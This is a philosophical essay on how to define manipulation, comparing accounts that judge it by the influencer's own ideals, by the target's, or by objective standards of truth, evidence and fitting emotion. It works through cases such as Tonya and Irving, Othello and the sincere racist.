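# Manipulation as departure from objective standards: truth, good evidence, fitting emotion and induced mistakes

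## What an account of manipulation has to explain

In everyday speech, to manipulate people is to get them to think, feel or do something by underhand or unfair means, without forcing them. A swindler who poses as a police officer does this, and so does a friend who sulks until he gets his way. Calling an act manipulative is usually a criticism, though not always a decisive one. Few people would blame an interrogator who manipulated a captured terrorist into revealing where he had hidden a bomb.

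For a long time, philosophers mentioned manipulation mostly in passing, as something that seems to spoil consent. A patient whose doctor has manipulated her into an operation, for example, has not properly agreed to it. Disputes about advertising, "nudges" (small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as putting the healthier food at eye level) and lately online platforms made a definition more pressing. In 2025, Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen published book-length accounts within months of each other. *Manipulation*, an editorial by De Marco and Davies for the Journal of Practical Ethics, announced two special issues built around Noggle and Cohen's disagreement.

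Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The second question depends on the first, since nobody can explain what is wrong with manipulation without some idea of what it is.

### Tonya and Irving

Noggle's encyclopedia entry begins with two invented characters, Tonya and Irving. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has given her his reasons without persuading her, and he is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten things Irving might try next, several of which have everyday names. Irving can guilt-trip Tonya by making her feel guilty for preferring her own plan. He can gaslight her, which means making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. He can nag her. He can also use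 emotional blackmail, letting her know that he will sulk, become unpleasant or stop being her friend if she goes ahead. In each case Irving is the influencer, the person who tries to change another's mind or conduct, and Tonya is the target.

It is hard to see what these have in common. Gaslighting leaves Tonya with a wrong belief about how reliable she is, and a guilt trip typically leaves her with more guilt than she deserves. Both are trickery, influence that works by getting the target to adopt a faulty mental state. Nagging and emotional blackmail need not do this. Tonya correctly believes that Irving will sulk if she refuses, and he pressures her by making refusal worse for her, though not so bad that he coerces her. Neither deception nor pressure is enough to define manipulation, because nagging need not deceive and the target of gaslighting may feel no pressure at all. Defining manipulation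 as either trickery or pressure would cover the cases, but Noggle points out that it would not explain why people use one word for both.

### Coercion, persuasion and reprogramming

Irving's tactics lie somewhere between two more familiar kinds of influence. One is coercion, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, understands as the threatened or actual use of force. He adds that an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays also coerces in an important respect. Coercion usually happens in the open, since a thief who demands your money or your life needs you to understand the threat. This openness separates coercion from trickery, but emotional blackmail is also an open threat, so it must differ from coercion in degree. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whose account Noggle reports, draw the line at incentives so strong that no one could reasonably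 expect a rational person to resist them. By that standard, the prospect of a friend's bad mood is usually too weak an incentive to count as coercion.

Manipulation also differs from rational persuasion, in which the influencer offers what he takes to be good reasons and lets the target weigh them. But defining manipulation as all influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion would include too much. For example, a candidate who dresses well for a job interview uses neither force nor argument. He hopes his suit will make an impression, even though one good suit is poor evidence of what he is like from day to day. Hardly anyone would call this manipulation.

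Writers on free will also use the word "manipulation" for something far more drastic. In one of Derk Pereboom's well-known series of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out, manipulators produce each of a person's decisions, including a decision to commit murder, by stimulating his brain directly. In another they program his psychology long in advance, and in a third they indoctrinate him throughout his childhood. Pereboom argues that the manipulated person is not responsible for the murder in any of these cases, and that the same must hold for a normally raised murderer in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Noggle calls this global manipulation, because it replaces all or most of a person's mental states. Irving interferes with only a few of the things that go into Tonya's decision. She keeps most of her beliefs and values and makes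 the decision herself. A definition has to capture this ordinary kind of manipulation.

### Why "bypassing reason" does not settle the matter

A popular proposal is that manipulators bypass or subvert the target's reason, whereas honest persuaders engage it. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Moti Gorin observed that if any view of manipulation dominated the literature, it was this one, and then went on to question it.

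"Bypass" is hard to define. If it means cutting out reasoning altogether, the model case is the subliminal advertising of popular legend, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink. None of Irving's tactics works like that, because Tonya deliberates under all of them. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation bypasses only conscious reasoning, by staying hidden. That fits gaslighting, but a guilt trip is fairly obvious, and a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose.

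The remaining option is to count any non-rational influence as bypassing reason, which condemns much that seems innocent. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, which appeals to feeling at least as much as to fact. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. Reason, properly understood, may include some appeals to emotion, but then the definition has to specify which ones, and that is close to the question it was meant to answer.

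Cases of this kind matter a great deal in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which gave rise to much of the later debate. In his example, a speaker reminds a listener of starving children in Rwanda and vividly describes their plight. The listener has been giving the children's suffering too little weight, and the speaker wants him to feel sad enough to give it the weight it morally deserves. The speaker influences him through sadness rather than argument. Noggle thinks this is plainly not manipulation and calls it a kind of counselling by non-rational means. If he is right, how an influence reaches a person's mind cannot be what makes it manipulative.

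### Three levers

Noggle looks instead at where the influencer is trying to take the target. He starts from the metaphor of a manipulator who treats another person as a machine and adjusts her psychological levers. The three main levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has a right setting, which is a norm or ideal that people ordinarily try to meet. To act manipulatively is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Few of us have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions to begin with, so Noggle adds in a note that, strictly, the manipulator must be trying to move the target further from the ideal than she already is.

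A belief meets its ideal if it is true, so the most obvious way to make a belief fall short is to lie. But a manipulator can also succeed without lying. A red herring may be true and still draw the target's attention away from what matters. A charity may tell no lies but keep quiet about how much of its income goes on salaries. Noggle therefore adds an ideal of attention, which is that a person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation.

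Ideally, a person's desires conform to her own beliefs about what there is most reason to do. Noggle illustrates a failure with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If they really did condition him, they gave him a desire to move that matched no reason he believed he had. Tempters also try to make desires depart from this ideal, because they want the target's strongest desire to be for something she herself judges to be second best. A person who gives in to temptation in this way shows akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a teacher who judges that it is time to start grading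 papers but stays on the couch watching television.

Emotions have more complicated ideals. An emotion is fitting when it represents its object correctly in kind and strength, as fear does when its object is dangerous. For Noggle, this first requires that the beliefs behind the emotion be true. The emotion must also be the right one. When Mary has to cancel a picnic, Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, manipulates him by trying to make him angry with her. Emotions also make some things stand out more than others, and they should make a thing stand out only as much as it matters. Jack violates this ideal when he and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays and he reminds her that her employer may be planning layoffs, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to bully.

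Shakespeare's *Othello* has most of this in one plot. Iago, who passes for Othello's friend, tries to convince him that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful with Cassio. On Noggle's reading, Iago does this by insinuation, without lying outright. Once Othello is suspicious, he begins to see evidence in things he would normally ignore, such as a misplaced handkerchief found in Cassio's possession. He ends up with a false belief and with his attention on trifles. Iago also stirs up Othello's jealousy and anger. Jealousy might have been fitting had Desdemona been unfaithful, but she was faithful, and Othello murders her in a rage. The faults reinforce one another, since the false belief makes the jealousy seem warranted and the jealousy makes further "evidence" more conspicuous.

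If this picture is right, almost no technique is manipulative in itself. Vivid description can bring a callous listener closer to the sadness that famine calls for. The same words would push a listener past what is fitting if she were already sick with guilt over a famine she can do nothing more about. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient the desires he believes he has reason to have is practising therapy, even if Skinner's students used conditioning to manipulate. The frightening pictures that some governments require on cigarette packets, one of Sunstein's puzzle cases, are innocent on this view if they bring smokers' fear closer to the real danger, and manipulative if they are meant to take it well beyond. For Noggle, counsel differs from manipulation in the direction in which the influencer means to move the target, and identifying that direction requires some view of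 where the target stands and where the ideal lies.

Gaslighting and guilt trips fit this scheme easily, but pressure fits less well, because Tonya may judge exactly how bad Irving's sulking would be for her and still give in. Noggle later tried to solve this problem by treating giving in as akratic, meaning that it shows weakness of will.

### Whose ideals?

Noggle admitted that he had been writing as if relevance and appropriateness were simpler than they are. Nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a situation, and reasonable people disagree about whether an occasion calls for anger or only annoyance, for shame or only regret. An account of manipulation therefore has to explain whose view of the ideal counts.

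Noggle saw three possible standards for deciding whether an act is manipulative. On the influencer's standard, an act is manipulative if it aims at a state that the influencer regards as faulty for the target. On the target's standard, it is manipulative if it moves the target away from what she regards as ideal. On an objective standard, it is manipulative if the state really is faulty, whatever either of them thinks. In 1996 Noggle chose the influencer's standard, partly to keep manipulation parallel with lying. Others, including Jason Hanna, have preferred an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill has suggested that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

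The choice of standard affects which acts count as manipulation. Suppose Irving tries to make Tonya feel guilty about her plan. His view of whether she deserves to feel guilty may differ from hers, and either view may be mistaken.

| Irving thinks the guilt is | Tonya thinks it is | In fact it is | Influencer's standard | Target's standard | Objective standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved | Undeserved | Undeserved | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
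| Deserved | Undeserved | Deserved | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Undeserved | Undeserved | Deserved | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |

In each row, one standard conflicts with the other two. In the last and strangest row, Irving schemes to make Tonya feel an emotion that he thinks is baseless, but it happens to be the one she ought to feel.

An ideal is objective, in the sense used here, if its content does not depend on what the influencer or the target thinks it is. It may still depend on other facts about the target. The right dose of a medicine, for example, depends on the patient's weight and kidney function, but not on what she or her doctor believes the right dose to be. Peter Railton took a similar view of morality in *Moral Realism* (1986), a defence of the claim that there are moral facts. He treated objectivity as a question of how far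 moral properties depend on anyone's states of mind, and held that these properties are "objective, though relational".

The ideals on Noggle's list can be relational in this way. Fear of peanuts, for example, is fitting for someone with a severe allergy but not for most other people. Which facts are relevant depends on what the target is trying to decide. The ideal for desires refers to the target's own beliefs about her reasons, but it applies to her whatever she thinks of the ideal itself. A man who sees nothing wrong with acting against his better judgement still falls short of this ideal when he does so.

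Philosophers of well-being distinguish subjective from objective differently. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, they call a theory subjective if it makes what is good for you depend on your own favourable attitudes, actual or idealised. Any standard that depends on what Tonya wants would be subjective by that test, but it can be objective in the sense used here, because what she wants is distinct from what anyone, including her, thinks the standard is. For example, delight at a job offer in Paris is fitting for Tonya only if she wants the job, and Irving, or occasionally Tonya herself, can be wrong about whether she does.

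## The case for judging by the manipulator's own standard

By the influencer's standard, someone who stirs up a fear he thinks is justified does not manipulate anyone, even if the fear is baseless. Noggle recognized and accepted this consequence in 1996. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to say what manipulation is, but finds it ambiguous in one respect.

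Noggle quickly dismisses objective ideals because relying on them means hoping that someone will manage to formulate them, which he does not find promising. He even doubts that there is an objective standard for when an emotion is appropriate, since reasonable people so often disagree about emotions. These are reasons to look for a more tractable standard, but they do not rule out objective ideals, since people disagree about many questions that have right answers. The positive case for the influencer's standard rests on two further arguments.

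### The parallel with lying

A man who tells his boss that his train was late, believing that it was on time, lies even if the train was in fact late. Noggle thinks manipulation works the same way:

1. Whether someone lies depends on what she believes, and not on whether what she says is true.
2. Deceptive manipulation should match lying, so it too depends on what the influencer believes.
3. Deception is only one form of manipulation, and a definition should treat all the forms alike.
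4. So whether an act is manipulative depends on what the influencer believes to be ideal for the target.

Noggle defends the parallel with lying by describing what an objective standard would imply. A woman who said something she believed to be true and relevant could count as manipulating her listener just because she was wrong. A schemer who lied in an especially sneaky way could also count as not manipulating, because what he said happened to be true. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, adds the example of scholars who taught that health depends on a balance of four bodily humours. They were wrong, but it would be odd to say that they were manipulating their apprentices. This example counts against using truth as the only test of a belief, but a test of good evidence would not count any teacher who had such evidence as a manipulator.

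The move from beliefs to desires and emotions is less secure, and Noggle himself says only that symmetry "suggests" it. He could also have modeled manipulation on being deceived instead of on lying. Lying depends on the speaker's beliefs, but being deceived depends on the facts, because nobody who ends up believing the truth has been deceived. The parallel with lying therefore supports a view about what it is to act manipulatively and leaves open what it is to be a victim of manipulation. Noggle takes acting manipulatively as the basic notion, though someone who cares mainly about what happens to the target would start from being a victim.

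One of Dunstan's examples is a problem for the parallel between manipulation and lying. His Casanova thinks that people ought to believe whatever makes them attractive to the person they are pursuing. A friend of his has fallen for a devout woman, so Casanova convinces the friend of religious doctrines that he himself does not believe. Casanova is lying, but he thinks he has brought his friend closer to the ideal, so by the influencer's standard he does not manipulate him. Dunstan's remedy is to fix the ideals for everyone (beliefs should be true, emotions appropriate) and use the influencer's view only to determine what meets them. This restores the parallel but makes part of the standard objective.

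### A rule people can tell they are breaking

Noggle's other argument is about what a moral rule is for:

1. It makes little sense to prohibit an act if the person doing it cannot tell that she is doing it.
2. An influencer may have no idea what the target regards as ideal, or what really is true, relevant or appropriate. She can be sure only of what she herself thinks would be ideal for the target.
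3. So a prohibition on manipulation makes sense only if the influencer's own view defines it.

The opening premise is stronger than most rules require. A driver who takes a bend too fast breaks the rule against careless driving whether or not he notices, and the rule makes sense because he could have noticed. If it is enough that people could find out with reasonable care whether they are breaking a rule, then an objective standard will often meet this requirement too. For example, a person about to frighten her neighbours can usually check whether the danger is real.

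Influencers also probably do not always know their own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but she does not consciously intend this. Dunstan describes a husband, Joe, who constantly runs down his wife's looks, abilities and friendships. He denies that he is manipulating her, and recognises it only later, in court-ordered counselling. Dunstan keeps the influencer's standard by allowing that people can be unaware of the depth of their own intentions. That may well be true, but then Joe could not tell at the time that he was breaking the rule, which makes the argument from prohibition much weaker.

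Manipulation is even harder for other people to judge. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. Noggle says that to find out whether Smith manipulated him, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that the rule should work mainly through guilt, with people examining their own intentions, and that it is poorly suited to blame and punishment. Friends and family are the most likely to know, and they usually have better ways of dealing with one another. Dunstan worries less about this, because we infer people's intentions from their conduct all the time. In one of his examples, nobody can see into a television preacher's mind, but there is evidence against her because she has spent ten years announcing the end of the world while growing rich from selling survival rations.

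### The sincere racist, the sincere advertiser and the sulking child

A racist who tries to spread racial fear may think that his listeners ought to feel it. He is wrong, but he is not trying to move them away from what he takes to be the ideal, so Noggle denies that he manipulates them. Noggle also thinks this sincere racist may be worse than a pretend racist who whips up the same fear without sharing it, because the sincere one holds the pernicious beliefs.

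The philosopher Gillian Brock put a similar case to Noggle as a counterexample: an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but is entirely sincere. Noggle replies that the sincere advertiser is not manipulating anyone, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. He adds that such advertisers may not exist.

Hansel, an adult, has agreed with Gretel to take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is her turn. He manipulates her by sulking so that, out of sympathy, she will give his wishes more weight than he knows they deserve. On Noggle's account, a child who sulks in exactly the same way does not manipulate anyone if she believes that her wishes matter more than anyone else's.

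Noggle defends all three verdicts by arguing that manipulation is one vice among many. Racism, he says, calls for refutation and education, and selfishness for attempts to draw out altruism and sympathy. He is partly right, because calling the sincere racist a manipulator suggests that he knows his beliefs are false, and anyone who answers him on that assumption will spend their time exposing his motives when they should be attacking his beliefs.

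The exemption also covers fewer cases than it seems to. If the racist invents a crime to frighten people, he is lying to them and so manipulates them, however sincere his larger aim. Noggle allows in a note that manipulation can put someone into a faulty state as a step towards an ideal one. Dunstan uses a similar point against Jason Hanna's example of a cult leader who sincerely believes that his recruiting methods help recruits see the truth. One method is "love bombing", in which members shower a newcomer with exaggerated affection. The members know that the affection is partly fake, so they are deceiving the newcomer even if they believe the doctrine.

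But some people are sincere at every step. Imagine a racist who tells no lies and picks out lurid true stories because he thinks they deserve attention. His listeners hear the same words as the pretend racist's listeners and come away with the same fears. By the influencer's standard, only the pretend racist manipulates his listeners, and an AI that sincerely held bad values would not be manipulating anyone either. This is tolerable if "manipulation" names a fault in the speaker, but much harder to accept if the word also describes what happened to the listeners.

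The sulking child raises a different worry, because her mistake benefits her. On this view, people manipulate less often the more inflated their sense of their own importance is. A husband who has convinced himself that his wife owes him constant attention can sulk to get it without manipulating her. The encyclopedia says it would be counterintuitive for a theory to imply that children cannot manipulate. Noggle's theory does not quite imply this, since a child who knows she has had her turn can manipulate as Hansel does. But it makes the verdict depend on her opinions about what she is owed, and a small child may have hardly any.

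Adults can have convenient opinions about other people too. Dunstan discusses Anne Barnhill's example of an adviser who wants the president to campaign harder. The president went to Yale and has a grudge against Princeton, so she reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. Dunstan says this need not be manipulation, because she may think childish rivalry appropriate for him even if she would not think it appropriate for herself. An influencer with a low enough opinion of his target could excuse a great deal this way. One remedy would be to require the influencer to make some effort to put himself in the target's place. The self-important husband would probably fail this test, but a racist might make the effort and keep his opinions. Werner argues that no requirement of this kind can make the view plausible and definite enough while leaving it irrelevant whether the influencer's beliefs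 about the target's ideal are valid.

Brock's advertiser points to what may be the most common case, the influencer who has no opinion either way. Most advertisers presumably want to sell cars and do not ask whether the longing they produce is appropriate. Klenk objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators usually aim to get what they want, and that the faulty mental states they cause are a side effect. In Dunstan's example, a busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is vegan without knowing whether it is, and it turns out to contain butter. The waiter has not tried to mislead anyone. He resembles the bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who differs from a liar in not caring whether what he says is true.

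Dunstan therefore loosens the definition so that someone acts manipulatively if he influences another person without trying to avoid making her fall short of what he takes to be ideal for her. Klenk drops the target's ideals from the definition and calls manipulation negligent influence, in which the influencer does not choose his method because it reveals reasons to the target. Both definitions still depend on the influencer's state of mind, which may be a limitation. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that when algorithms select what people see on social media, one often cannot identify any manipulative intention or attitude.

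### Bad reasons passed off as good

Noggle credits much of his approach to Claudia Mills, whose *Politics and Manipulation* appeared in 1995. For Mills, a manipulator offers reasons or arguments that he knows are bad and disguises them as good ones. Dunstan repeats some of her political examples, such as a candidate who exaggerates the economic ruin that will follow if her rival wins, and a politician who takes credit for a popular law that he had lobbied against.

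Noggle reads Mills as judging manipulation, as he does, by what the manipulator thinks. Her wording seems to require slightly more, that the manipulator know a reason is bad, which is possible only if it is bad. Taken strictly, it excludes the sincere racist, who thinks his reasons are good, and the bungler, who offers a reason he thinks is bad but which is actually good. Noggle would call the bungler manipulative. Dunstan finds Mills unclear on this point and suggests she could say the bungler tries to manipulate and fails.

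The two views differ mainly in what they cover. Mills's definition fits the manipulation of belief well, but some manipulators offer no reasons. In the Gospel story, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both things are true, and Christ already knows them. On Noggle's reading, Satan hopes that the desire to eat will grow stronger than Christ's judgement that he should keep fasting. Noggle remarks that such cases are frustrating partly because the manipulator has left the practice of giving reasons altogether. According to Klenk, Mills later widened her view to match Noggle's.

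Mills's account also has difficulty with manipulation that uses good reasons. Dunstan imagines two colleagues, Bill and Ben, in line for the same promotion. Bill persuades Ben to resign by accurately pointing out Ben's long commute and the poor management, but never mentions the promotion. Mills thinks people mostly have no duty to present every relevant consideration, so it is hard for her to say what Bill did wrong. Noggle can say that Bill meant Ben to overlook something relevant. But he then has to explain why an ordinary advocate, who also hopes her audience will dwell on her side of the case, is not doing the same thing.

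According to the encyclopedia, the political theorist Keith Dowding sets conditions for democratic persuasion that would forbid appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept or emotions he does not share. This is close to Noggle's view but stricter about emotion. A doctor with no allergies can properly encourage an allergic patient to fear peanuts without fearing them herself. Noggle's view allows this because its standard is what she thinks is ideal for the patient.

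### Judging by the target's own ideals

There is a good deal to be said for the target's standard, which Noggle quickly sets aside. The manipulation affects her mind, and she is the one complaining about it. If the sincere racist frightens a listener who regards racial fear as beneath her, the target's standard supports her claim that he manipulated her. It also protects people from experts who think they know better. The encyclopedia reports Sarah Skwire's suspicion that George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, in their book *Phishing for Phools*, call certain sales practices manipulative because they themselves find the customers' resulting choices irrational. Libertarian paternalists, who want governments to nudge people towards better choices, similarly defer to people's own standards. As Kniess (2021) explains in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, they start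 from the fact that people often fail to choose what best satisfies their own preferences.

Taken literally, though, the target's standard counts honest persuasion as manipulation. A doctor who argues a patient out of the belief that vaccines are poison would be a manipulator, because she moves him towards a belief he currently regards as false. A defender can reply that the patient's real ideal is to believe what is true, and that his opinion about vaccines is only his guess at what that is. But then whether the doctor has moved him towards his ideal depends on whether vaccines are in fact poison, not on what either of them believes.

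In other cases the target's own standard is too lenient. Noggle adapts an example from a referee, in which two rivals for a woman's affection are at dinner with her. One is a chemist who bores her by brooding over his work. The other mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that it will start him brooding. The chemist thinks the information relevant and may even be grateful for it, so by his own standard nothing has gone wrong, but his rival has manipulated him. Dunstan adds the case of a liar whose target already believes the falsehood. The lie moves her no further from what she regards as ideal, though the liar meant to deceive her.

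The target's standard is even harder to apply when the target's ideals are confused. Suppose Casanova is now the target, and a dealer sells him a car by lying about its mileage. If Casanova cares only whether his beliefs make him attractive, the lie may leave his beliefs as he thinks they should be. Dunstan expects even Casanova would feel cheated, which suggests he values truth more than he professes. Anyone applying the target's standard then has to choose between the ideals Casanova professes and the ones his reactions reveal.

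The hardest cases are those in which someone else instilled the target's ideals. Dunstan describes Smith, a child in a totalitarian state whose school makes him recite nationalist slogans until he grows up proud of his country and eager to serve the ruling party. If he also comes to think that a good citizen ought to feel this way, every new slogan brings him closer to his own ideal. By the target's standard, the Party then stops manipulating him once its indoctrination has succeeded. Gaslighting can end the same way, once Tonya is convinced that she ought to distrust her own judgement.

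One could try to discount any ideals that manipulation has produced. That would make the definition circular, although one might avoid this by using the ideals the target had before anyone interfered. This could work for Tonya, who trusted herself before she met Irving, but Smith has no earlier ideals. Anyone who says that the Party is manipulating him needs a standard other than his own, and it cannot be his teachers' standard either if they grew up reciting the same slogans and believe them all.

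## The case for judging by objective standards

An objective standard can explain how Smith could be manipulated even though neither he nor his teachers see anything wrong with his pride in the ruling party. If the party starves and imprisons the people it governs, pride in it does not fit the facts, and the school has moved Smith away from the attitude he ought to have.

Jason Hanna argued for a standard of this kind in a 2015 paper on libertarian paternalism. In a passage that Dunstan quotes, Hanna grants that the sincere cult leader steers his recruits towards standards the leader regards as ideal, but he does not think this is enough to show that the leader isn't manipulating them.

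### What the objective accounts require

Hanna suggests that people manipulate when they intentionally use nonrational means of influence and those means make the target's deliberation worse. On this account, honest argument isn't manipulation even when it is mistaken, because it is a rational means of influence. A vivid description of famine is a nonrational means, but it isn't manipulation when it helps a callous listener think better. Dunstan reads Hanna as wanting objective standards both for how people should deliberate in general and for which emotions suit which circumstances.

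Lies don't fit this definition well. Someone who believes a plausible liar is usually responding sensibly to what looks like good testimony, so it is unclear whether the liar has used nonrational means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna offers the definition for manipulation "or at least certain types of it", and lies may belong to another type.

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition says that manipulating someone is directly influencing their beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for them in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest, or likely not to be in the present context. The definition sets no condition on the means used. The word "directly" separates influencing a person's attitudes from changing the options open to them. People say both "he didn't mean to, but he manipulated me" and "he wasn't manipulating you,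 he really believed it". If Barnhill is right that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose ideals count, examples of usage cannot settle which standard to use, and the choice depends partly on what we want the word for.

Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This standard applies to how someone reaches a decision, whereas Hanna and Barnhill look at the thinking or attitudes that result. It is still objective in the sense used here, because neither the salesman's opinion nor the customer's settles whether a sales pitch left the customer enough room to think. How much reflection is enough depends on the decision. A borrower choosing a mortgage needs a good deal of it, while a driver needs very little to heed a warning about deer.

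Sunstein also relies on facts about what deserves attention. Some people object that compulsory labels on genetically modified food arouse concern without any objective reason, and Sunstein finds it plausible to call such labels manipulative. Sellers can do the same thing by making a real but minor feature of a product seem far more important than it is. This resembles Noggle's ideal of attention, except that the standard is how much the feature actually matters rather than how much the seller thinks it does.

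In his 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that a single definition of manipulation can cover everything and promises two quite different ones. He also proposes a legal right against manipulation, for which he thinks an approximate definition is enough. The law has its own reason to prefer objective tests, since a court can more easily find out whether a lender left a fee out of an advertisement than whether the lender thought the fee relevant.

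### Definitions in terms of reasons

Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo define manipulation in terms of the target's reasons rather than her faulty mental states. Gorin (2018) describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would change if the temperature did. Similarly, a friend who recommends a restaurant because the food is good would stop if the food got worse, but a friend paid by the owner would keep recommending it. Gorin adds that manipulation can leave the target's rationality intact, so people can be manipulated with good arguments.

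Renzo's *Manipulation and Practical Agency* starts from an account of how autonomous people should ideally decide and act, and treats manipulation as a distinctive kind of interference with this. Under his 2025 definition, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason.

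Renzo's definition includes getting someone to act for the wrong reasons, so it covers the case of the interrogator and the captured terrorist. The terrorist has every moral reason to reveal where the bomb is. If the interrogator flatters him into revealing it, he does the right thing out of vanity, but the interrogator has still manipulated him. A definition based only on whether he did what he had reason to do would not count this as manipulation.

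Definitions of manipulation based on reasons and those based on faulty states mostly cover the same cases, since a person with false beliefs or baseless fears will usually respond badly to her reasons. They can differ when the influencer interferes with her response to reasons without instilling any such state. For example, he might keep her talking until three in the morning, when she still knows what she ought to do but is too tired to resist.

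The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these definitions are hard to evaluate until someone specifies which kind of reasons manipulation interferes with, since reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, among other kinds. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient, unknown to anyone, is allergic. She has reason to take it given what she believes, but reason not to given the facts. Or suppose a detective wants a witness to testify against a violent neighbour. The witness has a moral reason to testify and a prudential reason to keep quiet. If the detective makes her ashamed of hesitating, he may improve her response to the moral reason while impairing her response to the prudential one.

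A defender can answer the question about the patient by saying that people deliberate to find out what they really have reason to do. The patient's beliefs are only her best guide to this, which is why she would want to hear about the allergy. The facts therefore determine what she is aiming at, but whether the doctor helped or hindered her efforts depends on the available evidence. A doctor who recommends the drug on good evidence has not hindered them. This answer fits Renzo's wording, since he speaks of interfering with people's efforts.

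The defender need not choose between morality and prudence in the witness case, because both give the witness reasons that carry some weight. The detective manipulates her if shame makes her forget the danger or underrate it, but not if it makes her take a neglected duty as seriously as she should. People disagree about how to weigh safety against duty, so they will also disagree about whether he manipulated her. Many cases involve no such weighing. For example, a dealer who lies about a car's mileage makes it harder for the buyer to respond to reasons of any kind. Definitions by faulty states also raise a similar question, since an ideal of attention depends on which facts are relevant to a decision.

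### What the target can complain of

A woman might leave a cult after six years and then learn that its leader believed every word he preached. She may hate him less. But his sincerity does not undo what he did to her mind, and she can still complain that for six years he made her unable to think clearly about her family, her savings or her own doubts.

Sunstein says that the mark of manipulation is often "a justified sense of ex post betrayal", a feeling that one did not have a fair chance to decide for oneself. The feeling has to be justified, so merely resenting the loss of an argument is not enough. But the word "betrayal" suggests bad faith, which is some reason to judge by the influencer's standard instead.

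A story in Sunstein's book shows how much bad faith matters. During the Second World War, the philosopher John Rawls heard a Lutheran pastor tell American troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese bullets. Rawls was furious because he assumed the pastor knew this was false. Sunstein contrasts the pastor with a man from a mental hospital who often visited Sunstein's father at work, handed him a large cheque and assured him there were funds to cover it. Nobody would be as angry with this man as Rawls was with the pastor.

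Insincerity, then, is part of what people resent, and the influencer's standard accounts for that part well. But if the pastor had believed his own sermon, soldiers who trusted him would still have gone into battle with the same false confidence and run the same risks because of it. They could not have complained that he was insincere, but they could still have complained that he gave them false confidence. Contract law recognizes both kinds of complaint. A buyer can often cancel a purchase because the seller misdescribed the goods, even if the seller believed the description, while fraud requires more than a false description.

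Those who judge manipulation by the influencer's own standards can often trace sincere propaganda back to someone who knew it was false. If a minister invents an atrocity and a loyal newsreader reports it in good faith, the minister manipulates the audience through the newsreader. This reply covers a good deal of propaganda, but it fails once the minister is dead and everyone believes the school textbooks that describe the atrocity, even though the pupils' hatred is no better founded than their grandparents' was.

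Objective standards also give people less to gain from convenient beliefs. Sunstein notes that people often believe what they want to believe, and that someone who predicts huge profits for his company out of wishful thinking is not lying. If we judge him by his own standards, he does not manipulate his investors either, as long as he thinks their excitement is appropriate. The investors may still have a valid complaint of manipulation if we apply an objective standard, as may the audience of the sincere racist.

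Dunstan allows that an objective approach would let observers identify manipulation without looking into the influencer's mind, but they would still have to know what the target believes and feels, and how much fear or anger her situation calls for. When two friends disagree about how angry a third should be, an objective standard may be no easier to apply than the influencer's own standard.

### Two ways of intending a faulty state

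Intention still matters when manipulation is judged by objective standards. Dunstan describes a handsome man whose looks make some passers-by envious as he walks down the street. Their envy may be unfitting, but he is not trying to influence anyone. No plausible account can count him as a manipulator, and the obvious way to exclude him is to require that manipulators intend to influence their targets. What else they must intend is more controversial.

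An influencer can intend a state of mind that is in fact faulty without intending it to be faulty, just as Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, without intending to marry his mother. Suppose a cult leader believes that anyone who leaves will be damned, and he wants his recruits to be terrified of leaving. The terror he intends is in fact baseless, but he does not intend it to be baseless.

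If a manipulator need only intend a state that is in fact faulty, this leader manipulates his recruits without knowing it, and unwitting manipulation may be common. If a manipulator must intend the state as faulty, the leader manipulates no one. The objective standard then adds little to the influencer's own standard, because the influencer must still believe the state is faulty, and the facts only rule out manipulation when that belief is wrong. So anyone who adopts objective standards in order to count people who believe their own propaganda as manipulators has to accept that manipulation can be unwitting.

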